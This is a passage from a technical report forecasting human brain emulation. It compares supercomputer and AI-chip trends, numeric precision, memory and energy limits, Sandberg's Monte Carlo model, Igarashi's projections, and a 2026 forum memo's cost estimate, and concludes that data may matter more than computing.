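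A third measure is HPCG, a benchmark that spends most of its time fetching scattered data from memory. El Capitan reaches only 0.017 exaflops on it (TOP500, *HPCG*, 2026), about 1 per cent of its speed on Linpack, the dense arithmetic test used for the main TOP500 ranking.

| What counts as an exaflop | Machine | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, measured on Linpack | El Capitan | $330 million |
| 64-bit, measured on HPCG | El Capitan | $34 billion |
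| 16-bit, theoretical peak | El Capitan | $14 million |
| 16-bit, theoretical peak | Colossus | $35 million |

The prices cover the machines but not the electricity. The price for Colossus is an estimate, and Pilz and colleagues expect such estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost 90 per cent of the time. They suggest that public projects often get larger discounts, which may be why El Capitan looks cheaper at 16 bits.

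The price of an exaflop on the same machine varies about 2,500-fold depending on how an exaflop is defined. The HPCG figure is probably the best guide for spiking networks, because spike delivery, like HPCG, consists mostly of scattered memory access, and CerebroSim reached about the same share of its machine's peak as HPCG does. For models with many electrical compartments, the price should be closer to the Linpack figure.

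HPCG speeds have also improved far less than Linpack speeds. The Japanese machine Fugaku first led the HPCG ranking in June 2020. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG.

Prices already differed this much in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate over whether to count consumer graphics chips as costing $0.20 per billion FLOP/s. At that price, an exaflop would have cost $200 million, about 500 times less than at Roadrunner's price. AI chips now offer similar savings, but again only if brain models can run on them efficiently.

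Even with 16-bit operations counted, speed per dollar grew more slowly than the 3.7-year trend, rising tenfold every 4.9 years from Roadrunner at 64 bits to Colossus at 16 bits. Some of that gain came from using shorter numbers, and chipmakers can shorten them only a few more times.

### Whether neural models tolerate low precision

Zanichelli and colleagues did not test whether brain models stay accurate with the 16-bit arithmetic and 32-bit state variables in their estimates. A calculation with the simple neuron described earlier shows why the two precisions should differ. At −57 millivolts, with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, its voltage should rise by 0.07 millivolts in one step. The result depends on how far apart the numbers that the computer can store are at that voltage:

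| Format of the stored voltage | Spacing near −57 mV | Change after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.000004 mV | 0.07 mV |
| 16-bit, standard half precision | 0.03 mV | 0.0625 mV |
| 16-bit, bfloat16 | 0.25 mV | none |

Bfloat16, a common format in AI training, has fewer digits of precision but a wider range than standard half precision. A simulated neuron whose voltage is stored in bfloat16 would never reach its threshold, because each small rise would round to zero. Standard half precision makes each rise 11 per cent too small. If the program calculates the change in 16 bits but adds it to a 32-bit voltage, the error in each step falls below 0.1 per cent with half precision and below 1 per cent with bfloat16. Storing voltages as differences from the resting level also helps, because floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near zero.

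Low-precision arithmetic is riskier when the model has to learn. Suppose a pair of spikes strengthens a synapse by 0.01 per cent. Half-precision numbers lie 0.05 to 0.1 per cent apart, so the change would be lost to rounding, however often the pair occurred. Measurements in rats suggest that a synapse's strength holds only about 4.7 bits of information, but a model may need many more bits to add up the small changes that produce it. One remedy is to round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct.

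Networks may tolerate some rounding errors, since real synapses are noisy. But rounding that always pushes a quantity the same way resembles the timing errors that raised a neuron's firing rate by 10 per cent in the learning experiment by Brette and colleagues. A direct test would run one learning network at 16, 32 and 64 bits and compare the synapses after hours of simulated activity. Until someone does this for a realistic circuit, using the price of 16-bit computing is plausible for synaptic strengths and much of the arithmetic, but doubtful for quantities that build up slowly.

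Low precision is also useful only if the program suits the hardware. AI chips are fastest when they use units built to multiply large blocks of numbers, but simulating a spike takes only a few additions at scattered memory addresses. The supercomputer LineShine, which has no such units, runs only 3.6 times faster on a mixed-precision benchmark than on Linpack, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

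### Why clock speeds stalled

The 27 processors that ran Izhikevich's 10^11-neuron network in 2005 had a clock speed of 3 gigahertz. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, about half as fast. Each generation of chips had a faster clock than the last until the mid-2000s, when heat stopped the increase.

A transistor that switches on and off uses power roughly in proportion to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

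In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor. If the factor is 0.7, the capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to 0.49, while the clock can run 1.43 times faster. Power per transistor halves:

0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 ≈ 0.49

Under Dennard scaling, halving a transistor's area also halved its power use. Designers could therefore fit twice as many transistors in the same area and run them at faster clock speeds without the chip using more power or giving off more heat.

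It failed because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows about tenfold each time its threshold voltage drops by 0.06 to 0.1 volts. By the mid-2000s leakage made up a large part of a chip's power, and supply voltages settled at around one volt. With a fixed voltage, the same shrinkage leaves the power of each transistor unchanged:

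0.7 × 1 × 1.43 ≈ 1

Each generation of chip holds twice as many transistors as the last, so its heat output doubles if the clock speed keeps rising. Even at a fixed clock speed, heat output rises by about 40 per cent per generation. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to perform more operations at once.

Most gains since 2005 have come from doing more work in parallel rather than doing it faster, and parallel work runs into the communication limit. LineShine, for example, has 13.8 million cores and performs about 1.4 billion operations per clock cycle, or about 100 per core, based on its Linpack speed divided by its clock speed. A program with that many independent operations can use the whole machine. Steps that depend on one another run little faster than they did twenty years ago, and in a brain model these include the successive updates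 of a single neuron. LineShine still has 155,000 clock cycles for each 0.1-millisecond time step, which is ample for spiking neurons.

### Memory and links improve more slowly

Processing speed is only one of the resources that a simulation uses. Zanichelli and colleagues cite growth rates over about twenty years for three of them: every two years, peak FLOP/s rose 3.0-fold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. The time for a tenfold gain at a two-yearly growth factor g is

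2 ÷ log₁₀(g)

The fastest human-sized simulation, by Lu and colleagues, ran 65 times slower than real time. For each resource, the table shows how long it would take to reach real time if that resource were the only bottleneck and its trend continued.

| Scarce resource | Growth in two years | Years per tenfold gain | Years to close a 65-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3.0-fold | 4.2 | 7.6 |
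| Memory bandwidth | 1.6-fold | 9.8 | 18 |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4-fold | 13.7 | 25 |

Memory access and spike traffic took up most of that run, so the two slower rows are the relevant ones. The wait can more than triple depending on which resource limits progress. This weakens Sandberg and Bostrom's argument that a tenfold error in counting the brain's parts adds only about five years to the wait. If the links between chips are the bottleneck, the same error adds almost fourteen years.

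A project can shorten some of these waits by buying more chips. Doubling the number of chips doubles the total memory bandwidth, but it helps less with the links between chips, because the traffic grows too. None of these rates covers latency. In the roadmap's records, the access time of memory chips took 18.9 years to improve tenfold.

Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with the Earth Simulator, a leading Japanese machine of 2004. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing speed but only 540 times the memory, so it has 320 FLOP/s for every byte of memory, compared with the Earth Simulator's 4. At the Earth Simulator's ratio, even the least demanding model in the roadmap's tables would have run short of processing speed before memory. On El Capitan, the coarser models run short of memory first. This change helps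 explain why Sandberg and Bostrom named processing speed as the harder problem in 2008, while the 2025 survey pointed to memory and links.

Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw that updating all of a model's data would take longer and longer, because storage capacity was growing faster than the speed of accessing it. They suggested dividing emulations among many processors with their own memory, instead of using a few powerful ones that spend their time waiting for data. Graphcore's chips, which have fast memory in each core, follow this approach.

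### Better chips and bigger budgets

The speed of leading AI supercomputers has grown much faster than either of the roadmap's trends. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted growth rates to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. Peak 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold in two and a half years, because the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year.

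Most of the growth came from spending. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year after inflation, so the speed that a dollar bought grew by only

2.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.3-fold a year

That is a tenfold improvement in about 8.4 years, which is slower than even the commodity trend. The figure is rough, because combining the opposite ends of the published ranges for speed and cost gives anything from 6 to 17 years, but that whole range is well above 3.7 years.

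The power needed by the leading machines doubled every year, while operations per joule rose 34% a year, or tenfold in 7.9 years. Almost all of the gain in efficiency came from better chips, because the buildings' cooling and power supplies were already efficient.

If these trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would reach 2 × 10^22 16-bit FLOP/s, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues think enough chips and money could be found, but expect power to be the main constraint. If spending stayed at the $7 billion that Colossus cost, growth in speed per dollar alone would give about 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s by June 2030, 24 times less.

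Growth had not slowed by late 2026. According to figures ITPro cites from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year in February 2026. By November, the two largest of the 96 data centres Epoch AI tracked had the combined computing power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the main type in Colossus. At about 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s per chip, the two sites averaged roughly 10^21 FLOP/s each. That is five times the speed of Colossus 20 months earlier, or growth of about 2.7-fold a year.

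An emulation project could benefit from this growth without paying for all of it by renting time on machines that companies built for AI. Sandberg and Bostrom made the same point about graphics chips, which scientists adopted after sales of computer games had paid for their development. They also warned that the market might move in a direction less suitable for emulation. This has partly happened, because makers of AI chips have increased the speed of low-precision arithmetic much faster than the memory and link speeds that limit spiking networks. The machines' owners would also have to prefer running a brain model to running AI. Growth that depends on rising budgets will end when investors stop increasing them, even if engineers keep improving the chips.

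### Megawatts and the brain's 20 watts

A human brain uses about 20 watts. El Capitan draws 29.69 megawatts according to Tom's Hardware, about as much as 1.5 million brains, and LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts. TOP500 (2026) lists El Capitan at 60.94 billion 64-bit operations per joule on Linpack, or about 16 picojoules (16 × 10⁻¹² joules) per operation. Smaller machines are only slightly more efficient. TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system* (2025) reports 70.9 billion operations per joule for a French one. At its theoretical peak, Colossus uses about 1.5 picojoules per 16-bit operation, including cooling.

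The brain's efficiency in the same units depends on how many operations one thinks it is worth. If an emulation takes 10^18 FLOP/s, the brain achieves the same result for 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, about 800,000 times less than El Capitan. If it takes 10^22 FLOP/s, the roadmap's printed total for electrical compartments, the brain's figure is

20 watts ÷ 10^22 FLOP/s = 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules

If the brain's 20 watts were divided among the operations needed for a sufficiently detailed emulation, each operation would get less energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing a single bit at body temperature. This breaks no law of physics, because the brain does not carry out those operations. When ions flow through a channel, the membrane's voltage changes by itself, whereas a computer may need hundreds of operations to calculate the change. Part of the gap between the brain's 20 watts and the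 many megawatts a computer would need therefore comes from imitating one physical system with a general-purpose machine, and better transistors alone would not remove it.

### How small and how efficient chips can become

Transistors cannot shrink much further. The names of manufacturing processes, such as "3 nanometres", no longer describe any real dimension. The gate, the part of a transistor that controls the current, is still more than 10 nanometres long in leading chips, roughly 20 repeats of silicon's crystal pattern. Halving that length twice would leave about five repeats, or a few nanometres, which electrons can tunnel across even when the transistor is off. If everything else on the chip shrank in proportion, two halvings would fit 16 times as many transistors into the same area. To fit more, manufacturers would have to stack transistors in layers, and the heat from every layer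 would have to escape through the same surface.

Energy has a firmer limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

An operation that combines two 64-bit numbers into one discards 64 bits, so without special precautions it must release at least 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules as heat. The supercomputer El Capitan uses about 90 million times as much energy per operation. The table applies these efficiencies to the roadmap's published totals for spiking neurons and for electrical compartments.

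| Efficiency | Energy per operation (joules) | Power for 10^18 FLOP/s | Power for 10^22 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, 64-bit, on Linpack | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 16 megawatts | 160 gigawatts |
| Colossus, 16-bit, at peak | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 megawatts | 15 gigawatts |
| Landauer's limit, 64 bits erased | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.2 watts | 1.8 kilowatts |

Landauer's limit therefore rules out neither model, but real chips will run into other limits long before it. A circuit that multiplies two numbers switches thousands of transistors, and each must use far more than the minimum energy to keep random heat from flipping its result. Charging the wires between transistors takes more energy, and some current always leaks away. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used these three losses to estimate an efficiency limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. Their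 limit is much stricter than Landauer's.

How much more efficient hardware must become depends on the emulation's level of detail. A spiking network that needs 10^18 FLOP/s requires no further gain in efficiency if its program uses the hardware well. If the program runs only as efficiently as the HPCG benchmark does on El Capitan, it would need about 1.7 gigawatts, and better memory access would help more than better transistors. To run 10^22 FLOP/s on 30 megawatts, 16-bit chips would have to become 500 times more efficient than those in Colossus. That would take 21 years at the recent rate of improvement, and CMOS might reach its limit first.

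In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected heat to become the main obstacle. In a 2004 study they cite, Erik DeBenedictis estimated that conventional supercomputers would reach a maximum of between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. He also estimated that a dollar a year could eventually pay for 5 to 8 trillion FLOP/s, including purchase and running costs. El Capitan provides about 15 billion FLOP/s for a dollar a year, several hundred times less, counting only its purchase price spread over five years.

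Spreading processors out makes them easier to cool but lengthens the communication delays between them. Chips that mostly store data can stay cooler than chips that mostly calculate, but Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that this would help, because they expected an emulation to update most of its variables at every step. With event-driven updating, however, most of the memory is idle at any moment, so designers can pack it more densely.

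Other technologies could get past the limits of CMOS. Reversible logic avoids erasing bits, so Landauer's limit does not apply to it, but the best designs in 2008 gave off a hundred times the theoretical minimum heat. Superconducting circuits work only at very low temperatures, but they can switch hundreds of billions of times per second. This would speed up steps that must run in order, which adding more parallel chips cannot do.

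Sandberg and Bostrom argue that computing has already kept improving through several changes of technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that large companies have strong reasons to pay for the next one. They think growth is more likely to weaken for economic reasons, such as falling demand or the rising cost of factories. Growth since 2008 gives their optimism only limited support. It has continued, but speed per dollar has risen at little more than half the rate they took from supercomputer data, even though no physical limit had yet stopped it.

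### Specialised designs

Gains can also come from using transistors better. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson and colleagues argued that software, algorithms and specialised hardware can keep improving performance when miniaturisation slows. General-purpose processors spend much of their energy fetching instructions and moving data, and programmers have long accepted wasteful code because the next chip would run it faster. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that slower hardware progress would encourage more efficient software.

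Brain models are well suited to specialized hardware because they repeat a few kinds of calculation a huge number of times. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that custom hardware could improve performance for the price by at least ten to a hundred times. In later benchmarks on the cortical microcircuit, the specialized neuroAIx system used a tenth as much energy per synaptic event as two computers with ordinary processors. Ordinary processors had themselves become about 20 times more efficient on the same network between 2018 and 2022. Newer chips and better programs both contributed to that gain, and clock speeds contributed little.

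Such gains differ from Moore's law because designers cannot repeat them indefinitely. Once a chip stops wasting energy on instructions, there is no more of that waste to remove. Leiserson and colleagues expected the gains to be uneven and to shrink as programmers explored each kind of calculation. A specialised chip also commits its owner to a particular model. If biologists found that models of synapses needed three more state variables, a project using graphics chips could change its program, while one with fixed circuits might have to build new hardware. Reconfigurable chips such as neuroAIx's avoid part of this problem but usually run slower and use more energy than fixed circuits.

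The small market for brain-emulation chips is another obstacle. Designing a leading chip is expensive, and AI companies spread that cost over millions of copies. A brain-emulation project may therefore find it cheaper to use less suitable AI chips than to design its own. The case for custom hardware becomes stronger once researchers have settled on how much detail to emulate, since a single human-scale machine would need thousands or millions of chips, which would spread the design cost.

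## Forecasts that combine the uncertainties

A project that buys its computers from others has to wait until they are fast enough for its budget. If speed per dollar grows steadily, the length of the wait is

years to wait = years per tenfold gain × log₁₀(required speed ÷ available speed)

An emulation that needs 10^22 FLOP/s instead of 10^18 requires four more tenfold gains. At the roadmap's two rates, 3.7 and 6.4 years per tenfold gain, that adds about 15 or 26 years. A shortcut that reduces the computation a thousandfold requires three fewer tenfold gains, which shortens the time by about 11 to 19 years.

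The same formula gives dates. El Capitan provided 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s for $600 million in November 2024, so reaching 10^22 FLOP/s for the same price takes about 3.8 tenfold gains in performance per dollar.

| Growth in speed per dollar | Years per tenfold gain | Wait (years) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, supercomputer trend | 3.7 | 14 | 2038 |
| Roadmap, commodity trend | 6.4 | 24 | 2049 |
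| Roadrunner to El Capitan | 6.7 | 25 | 2050 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 8.4 | 32 | 2056 |

These dates assume that the emulation runs as efficiently as the Linpack test. If it reached only 1 per cent of that speed, it would need two more tenfold gains, which take 7 to 17 years.

At a given growth rate, a tenfold error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date by the same number of years, however distant the target is. An error in the growth rate matters more for distant targets because it changes the time needed for every tenfold gain. The roadmap's two trends differ by less than three years over one tenfold gain, but by 24 years over nine. Growth also has more time to slow down or stop before a distant target is reached.

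### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) replaces these single numbers with probability distributions. In its Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats the process to generate 100,000 scenarios. In each scenario, emulation arrives once there is an affordable computer, a method of scanning a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

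| Input | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one roadmap level |
| Budget for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale |
| Computing power per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to historical data |
| Start of large-scale research | some time within 30 years |
| Time from then to a working scan | mean of 10 years, standard deviation of 10 |
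| Time from then to sufficient neuroscience | standard deviation of 30 years |

The S-shaped curves allow for an end to Moore's law. For each scenario, Sandberg resampled the historical data at random and fitted a curve that rises exponentially and then levels off. The curves vary greatly in where growth ends. For 2100, the middle 90 per cent range from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS (million instructions per second) per dollar. The upper figure is not credible, because even at Bremermann's limit, a physical bound that Sandberg cites as about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, the computer would have to weigh 300 kilograms for every dollar it cost.

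In 20 per cent of the scenarios, computing levelled off before it was good enough for an emulation. Among the rest, the median date was 2064. Sandberg also tried an exponential curve with no ceiling and a different set of historical data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus.

| Version | Scenarios without emulation | Median date in the others | Middle half of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, S-shaped curve | 20% | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 |
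| Nordhaus data, S-shaped curve | 51% | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Exponential curve | not given | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 |

The medians count only the scenarios that produce an emulation. The main version produces one by 2064 in 40 per cent of all scenarios, and reaches 50 per cent only in the early 2070s. The Nordhaus version has the earlier median but a lower overall chance of success, with an emulation by 2074 in only 37 per cent of all scenarios.

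Replacing the S-shaped growth curves with an exponential curve, which has no ceiling, delayed the median by 51 years. This happened because the exponential curve follows the average growth over the whole historical record, while the S-shaped curves reflect the faster growth after 2000. The choice of growth rate therefore mattered more than the possible end of Moore's law. Speed per dollar has grown more slowly since 2008 than the roadmap's supercomputer trend predicted, which is a reason to doubt the faster curves.

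Sandberg left storage out because he expected computers to meet the storage requirement at any given level many years before the processing requirement. Including it would also have meant estimating how closely the trends in storage and processing move together. The roadmap's tables support leaving it out for electrophysiology and finer levels. For spiking networks with event-driven updating, memory can be the tighter limit, so the model's dates for some of those scenarios may be too early. Adding a storage condition could only delay an emulation or have no effect.

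There may also be a mistake in the units. Sandberg writes that emulation is probably infeasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, which he equates roughly with the proteome level. The roadmap's total for that level is 10^26 FLOP/s, or about 10^20 MIPS if each operation takes one instruction. Perhaps he only mislabelled the figure, since 10^27 FLOP/s would fit the roadmap. But if he compared FLOP/s with MIPS in the model, it overstated the requirement a millionfold. At 6.4 years per tenfold gain, its hardware dates would then be 38 years too late.

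The model also leaves out the cost of electricity, although some of its emulations would use more power than the whole world generated in 2010. Sandberg says readers should take its predictions with "a great deal of salt" because they mostly combine his own guesses.

### Igarashi's projection

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Igarashi, 2025) extrapolates from trends in supercomputers, the classification of cell types, the mapping of neural wiring, and large-scale recordings of brain activity. It estimates that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain will be possible in about 2034, a marmoset (a small monkey) brain in about 2044, and a human brain probably later than 2044.

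Judging by computing power alone, the mouse date looks plausible. RIKEN's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* describes a 2025 simulation of the mouse's cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The whole mouse brain has about seven times as many neurons. At the growth rate between Roadrunner and El Capitan, a sevenfold gain in computing power takes less than six years.

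Brain scan sizes give a rough idea of how long after a marmoset simulation a human one might come. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a complete scan at 10-nanometre resolution would take about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse, 11.6 for a marmoset and 2,000 to 2,800 for a human. If the step from mouse to marmoset takes ten years, as Igarashi forecasts, each tenfold increase in size takes 9.4 years. At that rate, a human simulation would follow about 21 or 22 years after the marmoset one, in the mid-2060s. This is close to Sandberg's median, but the agreement means little because the estimate rests on a single interval between two forecasts. Igarashi's dates are also for simulations that need not copy a particular animal or run in real time.

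### The cost of running one emulation

A memo posted on an online forum in 2026 estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to rent, and could run at up to five times real time. The memo's author says the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendix that contains the detailed calculation.

The memo starts from the more complex model in the 2025 survey, which has five compartments per neuron. Updating all 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses every 0.1 milliseconds would take 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 98 per cent of it for the synapses. The memo roughly doubles this to allow for long-term learning, then reduces it by using event-driven updating and 16-bit arithmetic. The result is about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 3.5 petabytes of memory.

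Memory then determines the number of chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs

3.5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000 chips

The memo's central figure of 20,000 chips also depends on deleting weak synapses, possibly more than half of them. Nobody has shown that a brain model still works after this. It is especially doubtful that an emulation would, because weak synapses may hold part of what the person has learned. The upper end of the range is therefore the safer estimate.

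For processing, the author assumes 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the peak for 16-bit arithmetic without the matrix units, which brain models can hardly use. Together, 20,000 chips could reach at most 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and their actual speed depends on how much of that peak the program achieves.

| Share of peak achieved | Speed on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.3 times faster than real time |
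| 23% | real time |
| 10% | 2.3 times slower |
| 1.1%, as in CerebroSim | 21 times slower |

Running at five times real time would take 115 per cent of the peak, so the memo's central figures are inconsistent. The claim of five times real time counts only the time needed to update the neurons, which at full speed is 11 of the 20 microseconds available for each step. If the chips also exchanged spikes at every step, 15 rounds at LineShine's latency would add 16 microseconds and limit the speed to about 3.6 times real time. Longer synaptic delays would allow less frequent exchanges, but the chips would still have to deliver the spikes.

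CerebroSim's 1.1 per cent is probably too low for this model, because compartments need more arithmetic for each piece of data. But spike delivery would still be demanding, since each chip would have to process 4 to 5 billion synaptic events per second at one spike per neuron per second. The fastest single GPU in the microcircuit benchmark handled about 3.6 billion, but its synapses were fixed and it didn't have to exchange spikes with other GPUs. The GPUs in the human-sized run by Lu and colleagues handled no more than about 860 million each, even at the highest firing rate.

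Emulation in real time on 40,000 chips is therefore conceivable but optimistic, and the measurements do not support anything much faster. The estimate depends heavily on the level of detail. With 500 compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would need 230,000 H100s running at their peak. Reaching the roadmap's printed total for electrophysiology, 10^22 FLOP/s, would take 77 million H100s, nearly twice the memo's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2026.

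### Data or computing

Many researchers doubt that computing power will determine when a human brain is first emulated. Zanichelli and colleagues describe existing brain models as "severely data-constrained". Schons likewise argues that the main challenge is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters correctly, and points out that 1980s hardware could already run small networks of simple neurons.

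The gap is largest for recordings of living brains. In the 1980s, electrodes could record about five neurons 200 times per second, or 1,000 data points per second. Microscopes can now record a million neurons about 20 times per second, or 2 × 10^7 data points per second. Recording every human neuron 200 times per second would produce 1.7 × 10^13 data points per second. If the recording rate kept growing tenfold every 9.3 years, its average since the 1980s, it would take another 55 years to reach that level.

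Even that is probably too optimistic, because microscopes cannot image single neurons deep inside a large brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of individual neurons in humans will never be possible. Researchers building a human emulation would instead have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Holler and colleagues found some evidence for this approach in 2021, when they showed that the size of a synapse predicts its strength in part of the mouse cortex. It is unknown whether this approach can supply every other parameter.

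Wiring data are easier to collect because the tissue is dead and researchers can take as long as they need. Cost is the main obstacle. According to Schons, reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm diagram and costs about $100 in recent projects on small animals. A $1 billion human diagram would require about one cent per neuron. At the average rate of improvement since the 1980s, reaching that cost would take more than 70 years. But costs can fall suddenly. In 2025 Google researchers reported that their software PATHFINDER sped up proofreading, the correction of errors in the traced neurons, about 80-fold. The conversion from ratios to years is therefore much less reliable for data than for computing.

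Other researchers share this emphasis. The Allen Institute puts human emulation "a few decades away" and says that even a vast increase in computing power could leave gaps in what scientists know about individual neurons. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a 2026 review that rates models of a person's brain by how completely researchers can measure that brain and keep the measurements up to date, rather than by the number of neurons. However, the statements from Schons, the Allen Institute, and Zanichelli and colleagues are not independent, because Schons led the 2025 survey and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote it.

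Wang and Aimone ask whether the brain's size or its complexity will be the bigger challenge once computers can simulate it at full scale. The answer depends on the level of detail an emulation needs. If simulating spiking neurons is enough, existing machines have roughly the memory and nominal speed required, and data will almost certainly be the last requirement met. If an emulation needs 10^22 FLOP/s, a $600 million machine that fast may not be ready until about 2050, so computing power could still be the last requirement met.

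Sandberg's model is also inconclusive. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of successful scenarios with the main data, but in only 32 per cent with the Nordhaus data. Researchers also need computing power to fit parameters and to run the detailed models that show which variables they can leave out, so the amount available affects how soon they can use their data.

### If computing is ready first

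While researchers wait for data, computers keep getting cheaper. Suppose that a $600 million machine could run one spiking-level emulation in 2025, but the data needed to build the emulation arrive only in 2048. If the computing power available per dollar grows tenfold every 6.7 years, the same money would then buy about 2,700 times as much. The project could run thousands of copies, or one copy on a machine costing about $220,000. It might not be able to run one copy thousands of times faster, because communication between processors would limit the speed.

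Sandberg calls this surplus "overshoot" and measures it by the number of emulations a project could run on a $1 million computer when the first emulation arrives. Where scanning or neuroscience was the last to be ready, the number was most often below 1,000, but in a quarter of cases it reached several billion. He questions how seriously to take such extremes, which occur when the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late.

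The order also affects how much warning people would have. If hardware comes last, researchers will have emulated smaller animals for years before they can afford to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come after the field has seemed stalled for a long time.

### The forecasts on one scale

| Forecast | Target | Level of detail | Machine or budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
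| Sandberg and Bostrom | hardware for a real-time human emulation | electrophysiology | $1 million | 2033 or 2068 |
| Sandberg | real-time human emulation | random, centred on electrophysiology | $1 million to $1 billion | median 2064, if it arrives |
| Igarashi | whole-brain simulation | cellular | supercomputers | mouse 2034, marmoset 2044, human later |
| Schons | generic human emulation | wiring, learning, modulators and some non-neuronal cells | tens of billions of dollars for the project | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
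| Allen Institute | human emulation | not specified | an entire data centre | a few decades from 2026 |
| 2026 forum memo | real-time human emulation | five compartments, with learning | 10,000 to 40,000 H100s | no separate date |

Several of the differences come from definitions. A $1 million machine needs three more tenfold gains than a $1 billion one, which adds 20 years at 6.7 years per gain. Sandberg and Bostrom's dates cover only the hardware, while Schons's include the scanning and neuroscience. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any one person's memories. A copy of a particular person would take longer, but he does not estimate how much longer.

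Other differences between the forecasts depend on evidence. Hardware prices since 2008 count against the roadmap's 2033 date, and measured simulations count against the memo's claim of five times real time. Sandberg's dates for scanning and neuroscience rest on much less evidence, because no comparable project has been completed.

The level of detail falls into both groups, because forecasters choose it when they define their target, but biology determines whether the choice is right. The Allen Institute reports an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish. If those emulations work, they could show how much detail is needed to emulate a small brain, though a human brain might need more.
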